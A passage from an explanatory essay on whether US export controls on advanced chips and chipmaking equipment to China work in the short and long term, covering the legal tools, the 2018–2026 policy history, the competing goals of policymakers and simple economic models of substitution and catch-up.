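# Short-Term and Long-Term Effectiveness of Technology Denial Between Rival Powers

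## What technology denial is and two ways it can work

Technology denial means withholding goods, know-how or services from a rival state to limit what that state can do. Governments mostly practise it through export controls, legal rules that ban the sale or transfer of an item abroad or require a licence for it. The item may be a machine tool, a computer chip, design software or labour. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a comparison of American export controls in the Cold War and today, reports that in 2025 US officials negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to stop engineers at Tokyo Electron and ASML, two makers of chipmaking equipment, from servicing their companies' machines in Chinese factories.

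From 1949 to 1994, Western states restricted technology exports to communist states through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). Since 2018, the United States has built up new controls on the advanced chips and chipmaking equipment that China can buy. Both efforts target a rival superpower and need the help of other supplier countries. Many of the restricted goods are "dual-use", meaning they have both civilian and military uses, so controls that hold back a rival's military usually hold back some of its civilian factories too.

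### Denial, sanctions and containment

Export controls resemble economic sanctions because both cut off trade, but the sender's purpose is different. *International Economic Sanctions*, a paper on how well sanctions work, describes them as "intended to change a target country's behavior". The pressure is supposed to make a policy, such as an act of territorial aggression, too costly to continue. This kind of sanction ends, and trade resumes, when the target drops the policy.

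States that deny technology usually do not offer to lift the restrictions in return for concessions. The Diplomat's *Why US Export Control Policy Matters* (2020) explains that the aim is generally to damage the opponent's defence industry and civilian technology base by withholding what other advanced economies can buy. A denial regime could therefore succeed completely even if the target concedes nothing, because success depends on what the target can build.

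In practice, the two ways can overlap. Congressman Jonathan Bingham argued in 1979 that export controls, like sanctions, can also send signals and influence an adversary's behaviour (Foreign Service Journal, 2025). Goswami's *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* lists aims ranging from outright long-term denial to a short delay meant to get the target to negotiate, and concludes that governments have to judge each regime against its own objectives, stated or unstated.

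Containment is broader than either. It aims to keep a rival's power from growing or spreading, and it can include alliances, troop deployments and foreign aid as well as trade restrictions. A government can deny a rival one technology without trying to contain it in general, and Biden administration officials described their chip controls in roughly those terms. Chinese policymakers, however, see the controls as containment and as an attempt to block China's legitimate rise, Wilse-Samson writes in *Foundations of Economic Statecraft*.

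### Tactical and strategic effectiveness

Suppose denial is the aim. There are still two quite different things it might achieve.

*Tactical effectiveness* is how much a restriction raises the rival's costs or delays its plans in the near term. For example, if a bakery's only local mill stops selling it flour, the refusal is tactically effective if the owner has to drive to the next town, pay more, and put off opening a second shop until the autumn.

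*Strategic effectiveness* is how much a restriction changes the rival's long-run capability, compared with what it would have been without the restriction. In five years, the bakery may be smaller than it would have been, because customers left during the bad months and never came back. It may be the same size, because a new supplier turned up, or bigger, because the restriction prompted the owner to build a mill.

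Supporters of the American controls often describe tactical benefits. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a Washington think tank that favours the controls, writes of "raising China's costs and stretching its innovation timelines". The Diplomat's account also describes a strategic benefit, which is that the governments that impose controls gain a technological and economic advantage over the long run. That advantage is relative, and controls can affect both sides. *Balancing the Ledger*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, notes that the chip restrictions have limited China's access to equipment for next-generation production. It also warns that American firms are losing market share in China, and with it the revenue that funds their own next generation of technology.

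Both kinds of effectiveness are comparisons with a counterfactual, that is, with what would have happened had there been no restriction. A little notation makes this exact. Let C₁(t) be the rival's capability t years after the restriction begins, and C₀(t) its capability at the same date in a world without the restriction. The effect at time t is

C₀(t) − C₁(t).

Tactical effectiveness covers this difference in the first few years and any extra money the rival has had to spend. Strategic effectiveness covers the difference after the rival has had time to adapt. The difference may change in size over time and may even become negative, which would mean that the restriction had left the rival stronger.

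But nobody ever observes C₀. Suppose a Chinese factory masters some process in 2028. The controls delayed it by three years if it would otherwise have done so in 2025, but not at all if it would have taken until 2028 anyway, and the factory looks the same in both cases.

China's own industrial policy makes the guess harder, because the country was trying to replace foreign chips long before anyone cut it off. A 2006 government plan called for self-sufficiency in semiconductor technologies, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, and Naura, a leading Chinese equipment maker, received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, the year before the first industry-wide controls. In 2014 Beijing set out to build a world-leading industry in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).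 Analysts can therefore exaggerate the backlash by attributing all later subsidies to the controls, or exaggerate the damage by attributing every Chinese failure to them, since advanced chips are very hard to make even with full access to foreign tools.

Short-term measurements need the same care because stockpiling can distort them. The Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* reports that Chinese buyers rushed to import chipmaking machinery before the first controls on it took effect, and that ASML's sales to China rose 64.8% year over year. After such a rush, imports would fall even if the control itself did little, because buyers would already have the machinery they needed.

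### The chips and the machines that make them

A chip is a small piece of silicon carrying electronic switches called transistors, and an advanced chip has billions of them. An *AI accelerator* is a chip that performs huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel, which is most of what training and running an AI model involves. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. A developer's compute, the processing power it has to train and run AI models, depends largely on the number and quality of its accelerators.

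US rules grade these chips mainly by *total processing performance*, which is the number of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A fast chip is of limited use if data reaches it too slowly. *High-bandwidth memory* (HBM) delivers data faster by stacking memory chips and placing the stack right beside the processor, with a very wide connection between them. The Congressional Research Service reports that some experts regard HBM as a key chokepoint for Huawei's Ascend accelerators. A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain controlled by so few suppliers that it is hard to work around if they refuse access.

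Manufacturers call each generation of production technology a *process node* and label it in nanometres, such as 14 nm, 7 nm or 5 nm. The labels no longer correspond to the size of a physical feature, but a smaller number still indicates that the maker can fit more transistors into the same area, usually with less energy per operation. Regulators use these labels to set restrictions. American licensing guidance for SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, restricts technology below the 10 nm node and requires no licence at 14 nm and above.

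The node depends most on *lithography*, the step that prints the circuit. A machine projects a pattern of light onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating, and later steps etch the pattern into the material beneath. Shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. Advanced *deep-ultraviolet* (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. *Extreme-ultraviolet* (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them commercially.

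A factory without EUV can still print finer patterns than a single DUV exposure allows. It uses multi-patterning, which splits one dense layer into several sparser patterns and prints them in turn, slightly offset. Each extra pass takes machine time and adds a chance of misalignment, so the chips cost more and a larger share are defective. A ban on EUV machines alone therefore makes advanced chips more expensive but not impossible to make, which is why later controls also restricted DUV equipment.

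### The legal tools

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs export controls on dual-use goods. Its rules can apply because of what an item is, who will receive it, or what the recipient will do with it.

The *Commerce Control List* sorts items by technical description. Whether a listed item needs a licence depends on its destination, so an exporter may be able to ship an accelerator to one country without a licence but need one to ship it to another.

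The *Entity List* names foreign organisations that BIS considers involved, or likely to become involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. Suppliers need a licence to send them listed items. Because the restrictions apply by name, restructuring can defeat them. The Congressional Research Service recounts that after Huawei sold its Honor phone business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020, BIS did not list the new owner's company, and Honor went back to licensing technology from American firms.

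The *foreign direct product rule* extends American control to goods made abroad. An older provision already covered foreign products with more than a minimal share of controlled American parts. This rule can also cover products with no American parts if they were made with American technology, software or equipment. For example, a factory in Taiwan that uses American machines to make a chip for Huawei needs a US licence to deliver it, even though the chip never enters the United States. Because most advanced chip factories use American tools, the rule gives Washington influence over much of the world's advanced chip production.

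A licence requirement is weaker than a ban because the government can still approve exports. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes a review policy for each control. Under a "presumption of denial", applicants can expect a refusal, while "case-by-case" review leaves the outcome open. Between November 2020 and April 2021, BIS reportedly licensed exports worth over $100 billion for Huawei and SMIC.

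### US controls on China, 2018 to 2026

**2018 to 2020.** In 2018 Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act, which gives the president broad authority over exports, with no expiry date. The early steps targeted single companies. The first Trump administration barred ZTE, a Chinese telecoms firm, from buying American products for violating US sanctions on Iran and North Korea, so the ban was as much a sanction as an act of denial. The administration also cut off Huawei, hoping to keep its equipment out of the world's 5G networks. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* dates this to 2019. In May 2020 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei.

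In October 2022, the Biden administration shifted from restricting individual companies to restricting a whole industry. New rules covered advanced accelerators, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and the equipment for making advanced chips. They also required licences to supply Chinese factories that made logic chips at 16 or 14 nm and below or certain advanced memory chips, and limited how American citizens and residents could help those factories. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market, cutting the speed of the link between GPUs from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second to put them just under the threshold.

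In October 2023, BIS dropped the link-speed test and began grading chips by total processing performance and by performance density, which is that score relative to the chip's area. This brought the A800 and H800 under control. The update also added manufacturing equipment and, as the Stimson Center notes, extended licence requirements to more than 40 countries from which buyers might re-export chips to China. The administration separately negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to align their equipment controls with US rules. Nvidia brought out another modified chip, the H20.

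The December 2024 round of US controls targeted high-bandwidth memory, advanced packaging equipment, and deep ultraviolet and multi-patterning techniques. The Bureau of Industry and Security applied the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment and added 140 more Chinese and China-linked organisations to the Entity List.

In January 2025 the outgoing administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that exempted 18 partner countries, capped the computing power that most others could import, and presumed denial for China, Russia and North Korea. The second Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes how the administration halted sales of the H20 chip in April and allowed them again three months later. By August the licence terms gave the US government 15% of the proceeds.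 A licence requirement for chip-design software took effect in May and ended in July, after China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets. In September BIS issued an Affiliates Rule, which extended end-user controls to affiliates of listed companies. It suspended the rule in November for a year, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027.

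President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that the United States would allow sales of the H200, a more capable Nvidia chip than the H20. BIS put this into effect in January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which moved the H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Among other conditions, an exporter must have an independent American laboratory test each shipment, and its total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States.

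Since 19 November 2026, a BIS rule has required licences for advanced chips bound for any data centre in the world that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around the limits on physical shipments. The rule also formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the administration had stopped enforcing eighteen months earlier (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

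## What policymakers want from denial

Whether a denial regime works depends on what the government wants from it. American officials have named several goals for the chip controls and have changed some of them over time. In February 2026, more than three years after the first industry-wide rules, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, was still asking how to measure the controls' success (*A Changing Export Control Landscape*, 2026).

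### Sullivan's goals for the controls

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, stated the most influential goal in September 2022, the month before those rules came out. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he abandoned the older American policy, which he described as a "sliding scale" under which "we need to stay only a couple of generations ahead". In foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

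Under a sliding scale, the limit on what the rival may buy rises as the leader's technology improves. If each generation of chips is twice as fast as the last, and the rival may buy chips that are two generations old, the best American chip is always four times as fast as the best one the rival can import. With a fixed limit, the ratio would instead double with every new generation, from 4 to 8 to 16 and so on. *Back to the Future*, a note from the American research firm Rhodium Group, calls a fixed limit "freeze-in-place". The ratio covers only legal imports, and the rival may also make chips, smuggle them or rent them abroad.

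In the same speech, Sullivan described a more tactical goal. He said export controls could go beyond prevention to "impose costs on adversaries" and, over time, weaken them on the battlefield. He pointed to the restrictions that the United States and its allies had just placed on Russia, which he said had forced the Russian military to use chips from dishwashers.

In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership* (2023), an April speech at the Brookings Institution, Sullivan said Washington was protecting its foundational technologies with "a small yard and high fence". The yard is the set of controlled technologies, and the fence is the strictness of the controls. He promised to keep the controls focused on "technology that could tilt the military balance" and rejected Beijing's description of them as a "technology blockade".

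Limiting a rival's weapons and keeping as large a lead as possible are hard to combine as goals. A government pursuing only the first can stop adding restrictions once the rival's military cannot get the item, but the second goal has no obvious stopping point. Chips go into nearly everything, so a big lead in chips is also a lead in much of the civilian economy.

Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the Asia Society, thinks the "small yard" of restricted technologies grew to include whole supply chains, much as CoCom's lists had grown. In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, he counts more than a thousand Chinese firms that Washington has added to the Entity List since 2022. He also notes that the first rules treated 16 and 14 nm logic chips as advanced when leading manufacturers were already at 7 and 5 nm. Triolo blames Sullivan's formula for this growth, partly because Sullivan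 also called biotechnology and clean energy national security imperatives. This is a little unfair, because in his 2022 speech Sullivan asked for the largest possible lead only in "certain technologies" and gave chips as the example.

Others thought the restrictions were too narrow. Oren Cass, who runs the think tank American Compass, wrote in Brookings' collection of responses to the 2023 speech that the United States needed to decouple its economy from China's.

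Officials who ran the controls have also disagreed about their purpose. According to Triolo, Kevin Wolf, a former senior BIS official, has said that export controls were not a tool for maintaining American technological dominance. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, changed her public assessment of the controls while in office. After leaving government, Sullivan wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that Washington "needs a clear definition of success" in its rivalry with China.

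People in the current debate hold roughly four positions on what denial can achieve. Each implies its own measure of success, though its holders rarely state it.

### Denial can preserve a lasting lead

Sullivan's 2022 goal still has many supporters in Washington. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026 that export controls are important for preserving America's technological and economic lead (*AI and the American Dream*, 2026). The committee's leaders from both parties take a similar view. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, said in December that "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, had the narrower aim of stopping the Chinese military from using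 American AI against the United States.

The American AI developer Anthropic also supports tight controls. According to Rhodium Group's December 2026 note *Recursive Self-Denial*, Anthropic and many China hawks think that AI systems may soon be able to build their own successors, that even a brief lead could then be decisive, and that the United States therefore has only a limited time to use its advantage in compute.

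The measure here is the size of the gap between the rivals. Rhodium Group, for example, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute that Chinese firms can get, including what they rent abroad. By this measure, a control can succeed while China improves quickly, as long as the United States improves faster. If China catches up, the control has failed, even if it made every Chinese chip far more expensive.

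Warren's version has to be measured differently, because a wide gap between the two countries would not reassure her if the Chinese military still had enough American chips for its own purposes. A few thousand chips in a data centre used by the military could matter more to her than a million held by online retailers.

### Denial buys time, which someone has to use

A policymaker can doubt that any lead will last and still want controls for the delay they cause. Triolo, who is mostly a critic of the controls, calls them "temporary instruments" at best and thinks they make sense only as part of a long-term strategy of renewal at home.

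Sullivan had such a strategy in mind, in which the United States would build factories while China struggled to replace foreign technology. His 2022 speech described four pillars: protecting technology, investing in American science and industry, recruiting foreign scientists and engineers, and working with allies. Congress had just passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which provided $52 billion for chip manufacturing and research.

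Anthropic would instead use the time gained through denial to slow frontier AI development. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants limits on the pace because he thinks the technology could become dangerous. As Rhodium Group explains the argument, the United States can accept a slowdown only if China does the same, and export controls would slow China's development.

People who hold this view should judge a control by how long it delays the rival and by how the leader uses that time. If controls delay a Chinese chip by two years, but American factories and safety measures all arrive when they would have anyway, the United States has wasted the delay.

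Judging controls by the time they provide for safety work can lead to the opposite conclusion from judging them by the size of the lead. If American developers spend a year of their lead on safety tests, the lead shrinks by up to a year. Someone who wanted the largest possible lead would count that as a loss, while someone who wanted time for safety work would say the controls had worked.

### Denial speeds self-reliance and loses the market

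Critics of the controls make a commercial argument and a technological one. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF 2025), a Washington think tank, made the commercial argument soon after the administration restricted Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025. It agreed that Washington should keep advanced AI chips out of Chinese military systems, but thought stopping sales of a weaker chip went too far. Nvidia reported a $5.5 billion loss from the restriction. ITIF argued that the American market alone is too small to fund research at the level global competition requires.

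So far Nvidia is a poor example of this problem. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that Nvidia's share price rose more than 1,300 percent between November 2022 and October 2026, nearly the whole period of the industry-wide controls. Five large technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, and Nvidia has had trouble making enough chips for its other customers. American makers of chipmaking equipment fit the argument better, since they depend more on Chinese factories and have had no comparable boom in demand to make up for lost sales there.

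The technological argument is that denial creates customers for the rival's own suppliers. In Triolo's account of memory chips, a Chinese factory that cannot buy American tools has to try Chinese ones, and the toolmakers learn from the results. Memory is a good place to start because it does not need the most advanced lithography. The toolmakers can then apply what they have learned to logic chips, and eventually compete with American companies outside China.

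Many of these critics accept that the controls were tactically effective in the short term but dispute their strategic effectiveness. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* says the controls "undoubtedly" bought time but also encouraged a separate Chinese technology industry. Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* says they delayed projects and forced companies to accept worse technology, but that "delays are not the same as strategic success".

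They judge the controls by the share of China's market that Chinese suppliers hold and by the revenue and research budgets of American firms. These are easier to observe than a hypothetical gap. But a rising Chinese share does not by itself show that the controls backfired, because Beijing began pushing for self-reliance long before they were imposed.

### Selling keeps the rival dependent

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, thinks that sales to China help the United States. On a podcast in April 2026, he argued that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). In his written testimony to the Senate that December, he said that America is best served when the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

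David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, has made a similar case inside the government. Triolo summarises their shared argument as a case for keeping Chinese developers "addicted" to American products. Huang says nearly half of the world's AI developers are in China. If they write their software for Nvidia chips, they would have to rewrite and retest much of it to switch to Huawei, so every year of sales makes a later switch more expensive. Supporters add that American companies that stay in the market can see what their Chinese customers are doing.

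Huang also testified that America should get the most advanced chips first and be able to get more of them than any other country. This position is close to the sliding scale that Sullivan rejected. According to Triolo, the H200 was more than 18 months behind the best available chip when Trump approved its sale in December 2025.

The natural measure of success for this position is the share of Chinese AI work that runs on American hardware and software. But a high share gives Washington leverage only if it can threaten to stop selling, and each threat gives Chinese buyers another reason to find other suppliers. A second measure is therefore whether Washington gets anything in return for continued supply.

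Rhodium Group judged that the plan to keep China dependent did not fit with Beijing's pursuit of self-reliance. The October 2022 controls had greatly accelerated that pursuit, and Rhodium thought that selling older chips again could not simply restore the situation before the controls.

Whether the United States should sell chips to China depends largely on how far Chinese demand responds to American policy. If Beijing would buy American chips for years when it could get them, then controls push it towards Huawei, and allowing sales would bring it back. If Beijing intends to limit its purchases whatever Washington does, then selling creates little dependence, and refusing to sell costs American companies less than critics say.

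### What Chinese officials and companies want

Beijing's conduct suggests that it intends to limit imports of American chips. Triolo thinks that the Chinese government, annoyed by American talk of addiction, probably told companies in 2025 not to buy the H20. In August 2026, China allowed the first H200 deliveries to two of its largest internet companies, ByteDance and Tencent, under case-by-case import licences. Most of the chips that Washington had licensed for each company had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

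On 17 November 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce said it firmly opposed the new American limits on remote access to chips, and complained that they disrupted normal business between Chinese and foreign companies and destabilised the global chip supply chain (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, in the state-run *Global Times*). The government publicly opposes American restrictions on chips while rationing the same chips itself. These positions are consistent if it wants Chinese companies to have enough foreign chips to keep working, but not so many that they stop buying domestic ones.

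Chinese AI companies appear keener to buy. Washington approved exports of 150,000 advanced chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Suppliers are unlikely to have sought approval for customers with no interest, though the approvals do not show that any chips were bought. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst, told Tao that some companies had planned to run their AI models on the H200 and would now have to change their plans.

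Chinese analysts often measure success by how widely people and businesses use AI. Xiang Ligang, another of Tao's interviewees, said that the gap between the best Chinese and American models "could persist for quite some time", and that China still lacked the most advanced lithography machines. A state newspaper has little reason to exaggerate such weaknesses. But Xiang thought China could match or beat the United States at making practical AI cheap and widely available. Triolo cites a government goal of bringing AI into 90 percent of the economy by 2030, and argues that companies can do much of this with larger numbers of weaker chips. American controls might therefore keep the best Chinese models behind for years without stopping Beijing from reaching its main goal.

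China also practises denial. In April 2025 it began to require export licences for seven rare-earth elements and for magnets made from them, which American manufacturers need for cars and missiles. That October, a senior Chinese trade official explained that "we cannot have rare earths coming back to us in missile guidance systems". Sullivan reasoned in much the same way when he promised to restrict only what could affect the military balance.

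### Bargaining with the H20 and H200

Once each side had something the other needed, the controls became useful in trade talks, which made them more like sanctions than a policy of denial. In 2025 the United States lifted restrictions on the H20 chip and chip-design software within months of imposing them, reportedly in exchange for Chinese critical minerals.

In March 2025, when the administration asked for advice on its AI strategy, no major technology company dared to suggest giving China access to leading American AI hardware, according to the political economy magazine Phenomenal World (2025). A few months later, chip policy had changed abruptly, and former officials from Trump's first administration were writing to the commerce secretary to call the new policy "a strategic misstep". Other China hawks assumed the president was seeking concessions before the next round of talks.

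Policymakers who want the largest possible lead would be making a mistake if they traded away an effective control for almost anything China could offer. But a control that Washington will never lift is useless to a negotiator, because China gains nothing by making concessions. A government can pursue both goals only if it decides beforehand which controls it is willing to trade. The H20 restriction began as a security measure, so its removal gave Beijing reason to think that other security measures might be negotiable.

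The H200 followed a similar course. Trump met Chinese leader Xi Jinping in South Korea in October 2025 and said they had discussed Chinese purchases of American chips, though not of Nvidia's most advanced Blackwell line. In December he said he would allow H200 sales to China, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the United States government, up from 15 percent for the H20. This made revenue one of the government's goals, and the Treasury would earn more if more of the restricted chips reached China.

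AI chip exports to China moved slowly even after BIS began to consider applications case by case in January 2026. Companies asked to send 3.4 million chips, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to documents released with the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Yet BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that there had been only "minimal exports" of the H200, AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports.

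Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the three months to 25 October. If that revenue had covered all 879,000 approved chips, each would have sold for about $2,700, a small fraction of the price of an H200, so most of the approved chips probably never reached China.

On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments and had no current plans to resume them. Colette Kress, who was briefly its interim chief executive, gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Supporters of a lasting lead can welcome the halt, since it leaves Chinese developers with less compute. Ma expects a long interruption to push companies towards domestic chips. Critics of the controls fear this shift, which would also weaken the dependence that Huang wants to preserve. Those who support the controls as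 a way to gain time would have to wait to see how the United States used it.

Some members of Congress want to take such decisions out of trade negotiations. Brian Mast, the Republican who released the licence figures, introduced the AI Overwatch Act, and his committee advanced it in January 2026. The bill would give each chamber 30 days to review and potentially block a licence for advanced AI chips, and require BIS to refuse any chip more powerful than the H200, as Tech Policy Press' *Technology restrictions have become a central instrument of economic statecraft* explains. The White House opposes the bill.

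The administration has not settled on one goal either. In November 2026, days before Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen, it tightened the rules on remote access. Rhodium Group reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council, rather than BIS, directed work on the rule. Rhodium expects policy to stay muddled, because fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of the president's technology advisers make it hard for the administration to commit to either strict denial or sales.

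## Theory: why an early effect can last, fade or reverse

Both sides of this debate largely agree that losing a supplier hurts the target at first, but they disagree about the years that follow. By then, the target has had time to look for substitutes, its own suppliers have sold at home without competition from the leader, and the leader has lost some sales. Engineers on both sides have also gained or missed years of practice. These changes can widen or narrow the gap between the rivals.

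### Finding substitutes takes time

A factory cannot easily replace a supplier in a month, because its engineers have tuned the production line to particular machines and its managers have signed contracts assuming parts will arrive. *International Power* (2025), a study of how countries turn trade into political influence, builds its model on this delay. In the model, countries plan their imports before disputes break out. Once a dispute begins, the exporter can threaten to cut off supplies, because the importer can no longer easily change its plans or switch to other partners.

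The size of the first shock depends on how well buyers can do without the item. *Trading with Bullies*, a Silicon Continent essay on economic coercion, applies a rule from the economist Alfred Marshall. Demand for an input such as chips responds little to price if the input has few substitutes, or if demand for the final product also responds little to price. A small shortage then causes a large rise in price.

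Suppose a 1 percent price rise cuts the amount buyers want by only 0.2 percent. A control that removes 10 percent of the supply would then raise the price by about 50 percent. If buyers find alternatives over the next few years, and a 1 percent price rise then cuts the amount they want by 2 percent, the same shortage would raise the price by only about 5 percent.

China restricted rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010. According to Goswami, Japanese researchers then developed recycling methods and alternative materials, and Japan reduced its dependence on Chinese rare earths within five years.

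A substitute can also arrive too late to close the gap. If Chinese toolmakers need ten years to match today's best lithography machines, and ASML brings out two better generations in that time, China will still be behind. Many people think ASML's machines are the hardest item in the chip industry to replace because they depend on hundreds of highly specialised suppliers. But the Stimson Center reports that ASML's own executives regard technological leadership as more fleeting than policymakers do. So the early effect fades if the target develops substitutes faster than the leader makes them obsolete.

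The target may not have to copy the missing item, because its engineers can sometimes redesign the whole product or reach the same military or commercial goal another way. Dallas points out in *Rethinking Export Controls* that a chokepoint works only if the supply chain is linear and the final product is necessary for what the target wants to do. He calls a chokepoint that looks strong but does not meet both conditions a "mirage".

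### Controls give local suppliers a protected market

Substitution can bring the target back to roughly where it would have been without the denial. To end up stronger, the target needs a further advantage, and the one usually proposed is a home market that foreign competitors can no longer enter.

Before the controls, China had plenty of money to invest in chips but few willing customers for domestic ones. The Stimson Center describes a national investment fund that raised roughly $20 billion after 2014 and another $32 billion in 2019, with unimpressive early results and considerable corruption. Chinese technology companies wanted to compete abroad, so they bought better and cheaper foreign products. The Chinese technology blogger Boss Dai wrote that even Huawei had paid little attention to small local suppliers until American restrictions removed the foreign alternative.

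A temporary restriction could have a permanent effect if local makers' costs fall as they sell more. Suppose Chinese factories buy 100 machines a year, and the foreign model costs 70. Chinese makers have a unit cost of 100 − 0.4*y*, where *y* is the number of machines they together sell each year. With open trade they sell only 10, to a few loyal or subsidised customers, and each machine costs them 96 to make. Under an embargo they sell all 100, and the unit cost falls to 60. If the foreign maker then returns, local machines are on sale for less than its own.

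If instead the cost falls by only 0.1 for each machine sold, Chinese makers still have a cost of 90 even with the whole market. Their customers go back to the foreign model as soon as they can, and the embargo has only made everyone pay more for a few years. A protected market leaves the target stronger only if the market is large and production improves greatly with scale.

Local companies must also believe that the protection will last. They have little reason to build a factory if their customers may soon be able to buy American products again. The United States, for example, restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip and then allowed them again within a few months. The Stimson Center thinks this uncertainty no longer matters much for China, because Beijing now sees dependence itself as the danger and would keep replacing Western technology even if the United States lifted its controls.

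The incentive to innovate seems real. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that Chinese firms increased their research spending after an American rule cut their imports in 2007. But a firm can spend more on research and still be worse off, because engineers who spend five years reinventing a component they used to import can't use that time to invent something else. The firm gains only if the extra research produces more than the imports used to provide.

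### The leader can lose revenue for research

Denial can also narrow the gap by slowing the leader, as critics argue on commercial grounds. The leader's research suffers less if its companies can find other customers.

A hypothetical toolmaker with sales of 100, including 30 from China, spends 15 percent of its revenue on research, which gives it a research budget of 15. If it loses all its Chinese sales and keeps spending the same percentage, the budget falls to 10.5. If it can sell half of those machines elsewhere, the budget falls only to 12.75. If, like Nvidia, it already had more orders than it could fill, the budget does not fall at all.

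Estimates of the losses vary with how much of the Chinese market people assume American firms will lose. The Stimson Center cites an American Chamber of Commerce in China estimate that a complete loss of access would cost them $83 billion a year in sales. It also cites a Rhodium Group estimate of $1.4 billion to $5.2 billion a year for American makers of chipmaking equipment.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites CSIS papers on both sides of the question. In one, CSIS shares the critics' worry because Chinese companies may "design out" American components. In another, from 2024, CSIS found no harm to innovation across thirty firms. The 2024 paper came only two years after the industry-wide controls began, so its finding is better evidence about the early effect than the later one.

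Much depends on what other suppliers do. Dallas notes that if European and Japanese companies can sell what American companies cannot, American firms lose revenue to their competitors and get a reputation as unreliable suppliers. If allied governments impose the same controls, nobody outside China picks up the business, but every supplier then has less money for research.

Dallas also thinks lost sales are too narrow a measure. Companies that write chip-design software work closely with chip factories that may never buy anything from them. An American firm that can no longer work with a Chinese factory loses what it would have learned there, and the loss does not appear in its sales figures.

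### Lost experience can compound

*Hard Then, Harder Now* quotes the Pentagon's 1976 Bucy Report, which defined technology as the specific know-how needed to design and manufacture a product, and distinguished it from both science and products themselves. American officials came to think that teaching the Soviet Union how to make a computer mattered more than selling it one.

People acquire much of this know-how by doing the work. Engineers who have run a 7 nm production line for three years have seen hundreds of faults that no manual describes, and they bring that experience to the 5 nm line. If a control stops them from running the 7 nm line, they start on the 5 nm line less prepared, so a short interruption could have a lasting effect.

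*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader and a follower in AI development, and includes both this process and one that works against it. The follower advances partly through its own research, which speeds up as the follower becomes more capable. It also advances through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion stops if the follower overtakes the leader.

Whether lost time compounds depends on what one measures. Suppose capability grows by 40 percent a year on both sides. A follower one year behind has about 71 percent of the leader's capability, and will still have 71 percent in ten years. The absolute difference grows every year, but the delay remains one year. For the delay to grow, being behind has to slow the follower's progress. That might happen if AI systems do much of the research on their successors, since a developer with a worse system would then improve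 it more slowly.

Diffusion shrinks the delay that a control causes. If it removes a fifth of the remaining delay each year, a 1.6-year setback shrinks to about 0.8 years after three years. Followers also benefit because the leader has already shown what works. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes a paper's statement that "pushing the frontier forward is more difficult than catching up to the frontier".

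Lost experience should therefore matter most for knowledge that is hard to write down and that the leader's companies keep to themselves, such as how to run a chip factory with few defects. It should matter least where researchers publish their methods or change employers often. Controls on servicing and training both set the target back and slow the spread of knowledge that would help it recover.

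### A worked example

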